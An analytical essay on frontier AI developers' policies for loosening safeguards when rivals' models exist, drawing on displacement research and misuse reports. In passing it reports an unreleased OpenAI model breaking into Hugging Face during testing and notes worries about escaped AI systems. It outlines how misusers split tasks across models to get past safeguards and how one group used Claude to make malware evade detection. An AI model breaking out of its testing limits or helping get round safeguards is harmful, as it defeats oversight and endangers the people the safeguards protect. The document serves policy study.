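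The 2025 version was a large change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it is rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, seemed to be reaching Critical capability in hacking. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when it classed Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first Critical model and required stronger safeguards for it. It is unclear whether the new framework will keep the exception.

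### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has gradually allowed itself to loosen its safeguards in more situations. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate.

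Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still treated this as an exception to a firm promise. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February. It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

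Anthropic plans to keep or strengthen its current safeguards meant to keep its models from helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, even if a competitor's model, including an open-weight one, gives the same help. These safeguards include filters, access controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

For other decisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, allows what it calls marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026.

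Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Extra rules apply if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead. The report must then explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or building better ones
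- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve these reports. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report.

These rules make it harder to hide a large total risk behind a small increase, because Anthropic must estimate in every report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. However, Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is "high" and whether the analysis played a "major" role. If it decides the role was minor, it must disclose the analysis but does not need the extra approval.

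The policy also uses more than one baseline. One of its danger thresholds is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic suggests measuring that ability against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model could therefore cross the threshold even if competitors had already released equally capable ones. Those competing models would matter only when Anthropic decided how to respond.

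For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic has made two further promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match their standard or delay until it can. Neither promise applies if several companies have similarly advanced models and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover, but it does not commit to pausing.

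### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other four companies wrote less about competitors. The table shows the versions that Williams and colleagues reviewed in October 2025.

| Company | Version | How existing models or tools count |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower the recommended security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
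| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but it still notes that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry uses them. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the September version in a post they updated in April 2026, so the current wording may differ.

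Meta's test is the most permissive toward a company that releases second. Suppose two equally capable models could each help someone carry out the same attack. The first one released would count as critical because the attack could not happen without it, but the second would not because an attacker could already use the first.

There seems to be no public case of a developer invoking one of these clauses to weaken its safeguards. Williams and colleagues cited none. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen. OpenAI's 2025 comparison of gpt-oss with other open models is not such a case, because the company concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability.

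If OpenAI uses its clause, the public should know, because the company has promised to announce it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can compare a model with existing ones earlier, when they decide whether it is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. If the comparison leads a company to decide that it isn't, the company has no requirement to lower and therefore no change to announce.

### Three judgments about a rival's model

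According to Williams and colleagues, a developer that wants to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival has to make three judgments, each of which is easy to get wrong.

A company must first establish that a rival's model has passed the capability threshold. Companies find this hard even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only press releases and published test scores, and these can be inflated or based on different testing methods.

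The developer must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests a chatbot's answers can't see whether the company monitors accounts or calls the police. Two companies can also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

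Both judgments are easier to make about open-weight models than hosted ones, because a company can download a rival's open-weight model and test it directly. For example, OpenAI could test Kimi K3.1 Pro far more thoroughly than an unreleased Anthropic model.

The developer must also show that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. It has to decide what counts as a meaningful increase, which safeguards it could relax, and by how much. Testing the rival's model isn't enough to show how much total risk would increase, because that depends on what millions of people would do.

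The errors are also likely to favor weaker safeguards. A company under commercial pressure has reason to overestimate a rival's capabilities and underestimate its protections. If each judgment were right 80 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about half the time. The errors probably aren't independent, though, since the same pressure affects all three judgments.

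### When matching a rival would leave total risk unchanged

According to Williams and colleagues at GovAI, a company can match a rival's weaker safeguards against deliberate misuse without raising total risk only if three conditions hold. Assuming the two models are equally capable, people who intend harm must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

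A would-be criminal may use the chatbot already on his phone and never learn that a less well-known model would have helped him. Others may know of an open-weight model but be unable to set it up. In the earlier switching example, the safeguard averted 27 of 100 units of harm even when the old product was just as good, because some blocked users gave up. A company that dropped its safeguard because an alternative existed would allow those 27 units of harm.

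Two models can also be more dangerous together than either alone. Suppose a crime has two stages. An open-weight model succeeds at the first stage 90 percent of the time and at the second 10 percent, while a hosted model has the opposite strengths. Their average scores are identical, and either model alone completes the crime 9 percent of the time. Someone who uses each model for the stage it does well succeeds 81 percent of the time. If the hosted model's safeguards had been blocking this person, removing them to match the open-weight model would raise the chance of success from 9 to 81 percent.

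Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can combine models for malicious tasks even when one of the models has working safeguards. The user gives the stronger model the difficult parts of the task that look harmless, and gives the openly malicious parts to a weaker model without safeguards. A hosted model's filters therefore can't prevent every such combination, though they can still block difficult parts that look suspicious.

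Accidental harm fails the test more clearly because it grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a careless company's chatbot has 10 million users, and each year its advice leads to serious injury for one in a million of them. A careful company's chatbot has 100 million users and one tenth of that injury rate, so each chatbot causes 10 injuries a year. If the careful company weakens its safeguards to match its rival's, its chatbot causes 100 injuries a year, and the combined total rises from 20 to 110. The rival's chatbot was already available, but most of the people now hurt had never used it.

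The same reasoning applies to chatbots that worsen a user's mental illness or encourage suicide. The risk of losing control of an AI system also adds up across developers, and Williams and colleagues worry that several escaped systems might interact and make things worse.

A company that weakens a safeguard could also harm its own legal position. It introduced the safeguard in response to a known danger, so it could hardly argue in court later that the danger was unforeseeable.

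The argument for relaxing safeguards to match a rival's is strongest when the person they are meant to stop is determined, already knows about an equally good open-weight model and can run it. Even then, it supports relaxing only the safeguards against that kind of misuse. Refusals that protect ordinary users from bad medical advice would still be worth keeping.

### The collective-action argument

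Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that no developer can control the overall risk alone. It argues that if one company paused to build better safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe.

Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power they need. If one company publishes an equally capable model without such a safeguard, companies that use one still need the extra computing power but lose much of the benefit. A company can therefore reasonably promise "we will if you will", as Anthropic does for models that could automate AI research.

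A company could accept Anthropic's case against pausing alone and still have no good reason to weaken safeguards it already runs. It could lose its position during a long pause in development, but keeping an existing filter is a much smaller burden and still protects its own users. Anthropic's unconditional plan for its weapons safeguards fits this distinction.

The argument also treats other companies' behavior as mostly fixed, which Anthropic's own chief executive disputes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence,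 but if he is right, a developer's safeguards partly determine what its rivals do, and weakening them would do more damage than a comparison with today's models suggests.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, without waiting for its competitors, so that its safety measures can keep up. The pause covers releases, not all development. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation to slow the most advanced work, which would also bind competitors.

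*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, gives the new policy a mixed review. GovAI values the Risk Reports and published safety goals for making Anthropic more transparent, although both still rely largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, it prefers that a company be honest about its limits rather than make promises it wouldn't keep, but whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic applies it and how others respond.

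That seems fair. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives the public false confidence. But breaking a firm promise is much more embarrassing than using an exception written into the policy.

### American guidance and practice

The US government has mostly chosen to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. In July 2024 the NTIA found too little evidence to justify limits on publishing weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting future models. The NTIA wrote the report under an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

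The Trump administration went further in favor of open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish them and told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test advanced models, including Chinese ones, for national security risks. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, for example, give developers and officials a much better idea of what the model can do, but CAISI ran them on weights that anyone could already download.

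Hosted models may soon get closer scrutiny. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. Such evaluators could help judge how good a company's safeguards are, which is what rivals find hardest to judge from outside, but they could do little about models already on Hugging Face.

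The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted guidance on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. The second draft, published in January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. The guidance is voluntary and leaves developers to decide how much misuse risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

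California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in effect measures the risk from information against a pre-AI baseline. The law, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model behind a chatbot. A developer can therefore exclude a fact that is in a public textbook, but not one that is available only from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

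The law does not say which safeguards a developer must use. A company can weaken its published framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The companies' voluntary clauses also do not necessarily determine their legal obligations. OpenAI covers legal requirements in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic also handles such laws in separate documents.

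### The European exemption for security

The European Union lets developers consider open-weight models when deciding how well to protect a model from theft. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its Commitment 6, developers of the most capable models agree to guard them against theft and unauthorized access. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

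The comparison makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a file if a better one is free. The exemption also spares companies the expense of guarding outdated models, and it takes effect quickly. On Epoch AI's stricter measure, open-weight models overtake hosted ones after about six months, so a company that released a new model every four months would have to protect only its one or two newest.

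"Inferior" is hard to define. A hosted model could score lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but be better at designing proteins, so a thief might still have good reason to want it. Under a careful reading, the exemption would apply only if the open-weight model were better at every dangerous task. The exemption also depends on companies that never signed the Code, since a release by a developer in Beijing can end a European company's duty to guard an older model.

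Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Code allows the same comparison for safety measures such as refusals and filters. There is good reason to treat these more strictly. A thief who can download a better model has little use for a stolen one, but a company that removes a chatbot's protections for suicidal users puts its own customers at risk, and most of them will never download another model.

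## Which misuse a safeguard still prevents when alternatives exist

A safeguard on a new AI model can prevent misuse even when an equally good unsafeguarded model is public, as long as some of the people it blocks don't switch to the other model. The claim that safeguards are pointless in this situation assumes that nearly everyone would switch. Researchers in crime and suicide prevention have studied this kind of switching for decades and found that many people give up when blocked, though the share varies a great deal.

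### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists call it displacement when a blocked offender switches to another place, time, target or method, or to a different kind of crime. Sometimes a safeguard instead reduces crime beyond the area it protects, perhaps because offenders don't know where the protection ends. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, which gave more than 570 checks in total. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of them and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. A change of method, probably the closest equivalent to choosing a different AI model, appeared in 11 of the 49 checks for it, or 22 percent.

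These percentages are the share of checks that found some displacement, not the share of offenders who switched. A check counts the same whether a few offenders moved or most of them did. Only 13 studies allowed Guerette and Bowers to compare the crime that moved to other places with the crime prevented. In those studies, less crime moved, on average, than the measure prevented.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the underlying studies had designs too weak for confident conclusions. Displacement can also go unnoticed, as when a burglar switches to internet fraud and disappears from the local crime figures. A later review of 43 studies, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found displacement uncommon. It looked at medium-sized and large areas, where offenders who move a few streets away still show up in the data.

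A safeguard's value depends more on who the offenders are than on how often offenders switch to alternatives on average. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, career criminals and people paying for a drug addiction are more likely to switch than opportunists. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. Offenders also prefer methods they already know, and even determined ones need time to learn new ones. When Sweden tightened identification rules for cashing checks, fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no rise in the other crimes they examined.

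A safeguard prevents less misuse when people can switch to an alternative. Some hijackers turned to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors, and some criminals kept using magazines that were exempt from the 1994 ban.

### When British gas stopped being poisonous

The best-known study of switching concerns suicide. The gas piped into British homes used to be made from coal and contained carbon monoxide. From the late 1950s, suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, eventually by changing to natural gas. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40 percent of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

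In 1963, there were roughly 2,290 suicides by gas and 3,430 by other methods. If nearly all the 1975 suicides were by other methods, suicides by those methods had risen by about 260. If that number would otherwise have stayed level, at most about 12 percent of the people who would have used gas died by another method instead.

The pattern is quite different in other countries. In *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) collected figures from 62 studies. The table uses their rates per 100,000 people to compare the fall in gas suicides with the change in suicides by all other methods.

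| Place and period | Change in gas suicides | Change in other suicides | Rise as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −8.65 | +0.65 | 8% |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −4.00 | +3.06 | 77% |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | −1.36 | +3.42 | 251% |

Switching from gas to other methods can't explain most of the Dutch rise in suicides by those methods, because that rise was two and a half times as large as the fall in gas suicides. Something else was pushing suicide up in the Netherlands, and perhaps in Scotland too. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, examined whether such rises had hidden the effect of safer gas in the two countries.

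The English figure is also less certain than it looks. Lim and colleagues found that suicides by other methods in England and Wales were 28 percent higher ten years after the change than in the year before it. If gas accounted for 40 percent of suicides at the start, that rise would offset nearly half the fall in gas suicides. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group but that other suicides generally rose, in some groups markedly. According to *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan*, David Gunnell and colleagues later concluded that an increase in overdose deaths among women and younger men had partly offset the gains.

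Across 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides, car exhaust and medicines, Lim and colleagues found almost no relationship between the fall in suicides by the restricted method and the change in suicides by other methods. The estimated slope was −0.06 (95 percent confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14), whereas one-for-one switching would have given −1. The calculation does not adjust for trends that were already under way, so it is weak evidence about any one country, but it is evidence against the idea that people nearly always switch methods.

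*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* gives two reasons why restricting a method saves lives. Suicidal crises are usually short, so a crisis can pass before the person finds another method. And people who switch often use a less lethal method, so more of them survive.

*Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) examines the arrival of a new method rather than the removal of one. Between 1919 and 1935, gas suicides in England and Wales rose from 0.9 to 6.0 per 100,000. Suicides by other methods fell by 2.2 per 100,000, so some people probably used gas instead of another method, but the total rate still rose by 2.9. The First World War had distorted the earlier rates, so the researchers couldn't compare this rise with a normal trend.

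The coal gas case only partly supports safeguards on AI models. People often plan the misuse of an AI model over weeks, so a short delay may achieve less. More importantly, suppliers changed the gas in every home, whereas a safeguard on a new AI model leaves the old models available. Catalytic converters are a closer parallel, because governments required them only on new cars. They make exhaust much less poisonous, and in England and Wales exhaust suicides fell by 58 percent between 1992 and 1998. In Australia, however, exhaust suicides were 36 percent more common nine years after the 1986 rule than just before it. Lim and colleagues attribute the weaker results for cars partly to the old cars still on the road.

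### Three groups with different alternatives

Commey accounts for the differences between people in a mathematical model of whether a developer should restrict an AI model or publish its weights. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal a model, train their own on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign one. Opportunistic misusers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many separate organizations and software maintainers who would use the model to protect themselves and others.

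While the developer restricts the model, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute that is good enough. Each group has a constant rate of finding one. At a rate of 0.2 a year the average wait is five years, and at 1.5 a year it is eight months. The chance of still having no substitute after a given time is e^(−rate × time). Publishing the model gives it to everyone at once, so what publication adds to a group's expected capability at that time is

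added capability = usefulness × e^(−rate × time)

In one of Commey's examples, the adversary finds substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and the defender at 1.5, and the model is equally useful to both.

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability added by release, after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversary | 0.2 | 18% | 0.819 |
| Defender | 1.5 | 78% | 0.223 |
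| Opportunist who never finds a substitute | 0 | 0% | 1.000 |

A release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary as to the defender, because most defenders would have found a substitute anyway. The opportunist's row is not part of the example. It is based on Commey's remark that people with almost no access to substitutes gain nearly the full benefit of a release.

Commey worries more about the opposite case, where spies and criminal gangs find substitutes faster than hospitals and volunteer programmers do. Swapping the two rates would give the defender 0.819 and the adversary 0.223, so a restriction would mainly hold back the defender. Even then, release can add more to the adversary than to the defender if the model is much more useful for attack. For example, with rates of 2 for the adversary and 0.5 for the defender, and a model five times as useful to the adversary, release adds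 0.677 to the adversary and 0.607 to the defender.

These figures do not measure harm. A small gain for a group that can shut down a power grid may cause more harm than a large gain for thousands of amateurs.

Another assumption in the model is that each group finds its substitute independently, which fits theft better than publication. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, everyone with the money and skill to run it got a substitute on the same day. The measured lag of open-weight models doesn't supply the missing rates either, because it measures when a file became available, and a small hospital might need another year to start using it.

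### When a removable safeguard is worth having

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, but still finds that such safeguards can be worth including. Opportunists may not know how to remove a model's refusals, or may not bother. But refusals also hinder defenders, whose legitimate requests can look like attacks.

Suppose opportunists would do 100 units of harm a year with an unrestricted open-weight model, and the default safeguards deter 62 percent of it. Suppose also that defenders would use the same model to prevent 300 units of harm, and the safeguards make their work 13 percent less effective. Both percentages are Commey's illustrative starting values. The safeguards then prevent 62 units of harm, while defenders prevent 39 fewer, so the safeguards reduce harm overall. If defenders would otherwise prevent 500 units, they prevent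 65 fewer, and the safeguards do slightly more harm than good. The break-even point is about 477 units. Commey's full comparison also includes other benefits of an unrestricted model and the lasting damage from a release that no one can undo.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After the break-in by an unreleased OpenAI model in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to use hosted models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

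Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested open-weight model ready for work that hosted models reject. That is sensible for a company with its own security engineers, but a small business under attack would more likely need the hosted provider to verify its identity and lift the restriction quickly.

### How the best policy changes with the assumptions

Commey compares four policies: hosted access only, open weights with default safeguards, open weights with almost no restrictions, and early access for selected defenders before a public release. He ran the model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, hosted access in 18.3 percent and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8 percent.

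The 44 percent figure is not the probability that publishing with safeguards is best, because Commey chose the ranges to illustrate competing effects and did not estimate them from data. Hosted access was best in 7.7 percent of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widened them, the latter almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent.

The direction of each effect is more informative than the shares. Hosted access came out ahead in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest. Faster substitution by sophisticated adversaries cut the share for hosted access from 25.3 to 12.9 percent. The ordinary benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, mattered at least as much. As those benefits grew, the share fell from 31.5 to 6.5 percent.

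Someone who argues that sophisticated adversaries already have substitutes has addressed one of thirteen inputs. Several of the others have no good measurements, including how much harm would come from people who couldn't do it without an easy public release, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work.

### What known misusers have done

Developers' reports on the accounts they ban are the main public evidence about real misusers. They show that many capable misusers still use hosted models, even though they could download one that nobody monitors.

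Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those behind the operations included suspected state-sponsored groups, extortionists, spyware vendors and lone activists. One group, which Anthropic connects to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected its malware, the group used Claude to rewrite the code until the software stopped detecting it.

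Good open-weight models are available in China, but some users there still seem to choose ChatGPT. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. Those users may have chosen ChatGPT partly because it was convenient. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* says the users in a phishing and scripting case mostly wanted to do their existing work a little more efficiently. If a hosted model saves someone an hour a day, they may go back to working by hand if they are banned.

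These reports can't show what share of misusers choose hosted models, because a developer sees only its own customers, not the criminals who went straight to a downloaded model. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 says that harms such as AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

It is even harder to find out what people do after a refusal or a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest thing to an observed switch to an alternative. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of staff and ran AI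 models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines.

The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but that doesn't mean an open-weight model took ChatGPT's place, since the staff could have written the plan themselves. The user kept using ChatGPT for paperwork, which is how OpenAI learned about the campaign.

For other misusers, the easiest way back to a hosted model was through someone else's account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption and used it to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Anthropic found that extortionists had stolen a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

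The claim that skilled attackers are moving to open-weight models still rests largely on inference. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's commentary, says more sophisticated attackers "may" deliberately use open-source models to avoid monitoring. They very likely do in some cases, but the clearest documented switch from a hosted model that refused to an open-weight one was made by the victims of an attack, the Hugging Face team.

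### Harms that already rely on open models

People who make synthetic child sexual abuse imagery switched to open models years ago, and modified open image models are the most common tools for making it. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. A safeguard on a new hosted image model does little to stop people who already have a modified open model on their own computers.

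A safeguard can still prevent a great deal of misuse when alternatives exist. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, discovered that it would edit photographs of real people to undress them. Open image models that could do the same had been available for years. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

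Grok made the abuse as easy as typing a reply. If each user had first had to install and modify an image model, very likely no more than a small fraction of the images would have existed. Some of those users would no doubt have found another tool, and the public attention probably drew in people who were only curious. X later restricted the feature under pressure from several governments.

### Three cases compared

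The effect of a safeguard depends on who is asking for help and what else that person can use. Developers often don't specify either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe a potential misuser by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and available time. For example, a rich novice can rent a server for a large open-weight model but may not understand its answers, while an expert who would understand them may not be able to afford the server.

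The table applies the earlier substitution formula to different groups of users. Each row starts from 100 units of harm, the amount the group would do with the new model if the model had no safeguard. All the inputs are invented, including the assumption that experts get past the safeguard half the time and novices a tenth of the time.

| Who the safeguard blocks | Share of blocked users who switch | Harm everyone could do with the old model | Harm averted |
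|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team that holds an equal substitute | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Novice with little access to one | 10% | 50 | 85.5 |
| Expert team, when the new model exceeds all others | 100% | 40 | 30 |
| Novice, when the new model exceeds all others | 10% | 20 | 88.2 |

The rows don't show which group matters more, because 100 units of harm could mean an expert team disabling a hospital network or novices running many clumsy scams.

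The objection to safeguards is right about **an expert team that already has a substitute**. If the team's own model is as good for every step of the job, a new model's refusal to help changes nothing. In Commey's model, restricting the new AI model then makes sense only if the misuse this prevents among other people, plus the lasting risks of release, outweighs what defenders lose. Monitoring may still be useful against a team that uses a hosted model for even part of its work, because that use can give the team away, as it did the Russian group. This kind of monitoring can't catch a team that works only on its own machines.

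For now, safeguards keep most of their value against novices who have no substitute for the protected model. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. An open-weight model with the same knowledge weakens that protection only to the extent that novices can find it, run it and follow its advice.

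The harm a safeguard averts could fall quickly if a website offered an unsafeguarded model through a simple chat window. Suppose 70 percent of blocked novices then switched, and the old model let them do 90 units of harm instead of 50. The safeguard would avert about 33 units instead of 85.5. Developers of hosted models can do little about such a site, but payment companies, search engines and the police can make it harder to find and use.

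When a new model is more capable than any already in circulation, even an expert team loses some capability if the model refuses to help, because the best alternative is worse. In the cases it reported, Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, although attackers used its less capable ones. It says safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful cyber work. This is encouraging but far from proof that the safeguards prevented misuse, since the models were newer and Anthropic may have missed some cases.

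A safeguard on a new model adds protection only if the model is better than existing alternatives at the task the misuser cares about. A record score in mathematics doesn't help a scammer, so a safeguard against scams would be worth no more on a model with that score than on last year's model. A better model's advantage lasts only until an open-weight model catches up on the misuser's task. In AISI's July 2026 tests, open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on hacking. If the developer publishes the new model's weights instead of hosting it, expert teams don't have to wait for another model to catch up.

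## What can be done with the time a safeguard buys

A safeguard on a leading hosted model usually delays wide access to a dangerous capability rather than preventing it, because open-weight models have recently caught up within months. The value of the delay depends on what people do in the meantime. If a hospital fixes the holes in its network before anyone can download a model that would find them, the model's release will do it little harm, but if it fixes none, the safeguard will only have postponed the attack.

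### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, the limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. Toner was answering a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

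She separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government has to watch only a few companies with enormous computing clusters to keep track of the most capable models at any given time. But it has to watch more people every year to stop anyone from getting a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, because that capability keeps getting cheaper.

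Nuclear weapons have been easier to control. The controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but governments could enforce them to some extent because weapons need enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out. Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a weapon kept falling until the traces in the soil of any large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch every landowner and would still miss some.

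Toner would therefore use the buffer to prepare defenses, many of which don't involve AI. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning the recovery from a major cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She calls these a sketch because she isn't an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also urges more work on adaptation, to complement changes to what models can do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls for making society more resilient before the chance to intervene passes.

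### How falling costs spread a capability

An AI capability spreads partly because training gets cheaper. Chips deliver more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

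"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore reach a new capability first and have something better by the time smaller groups can afford it.

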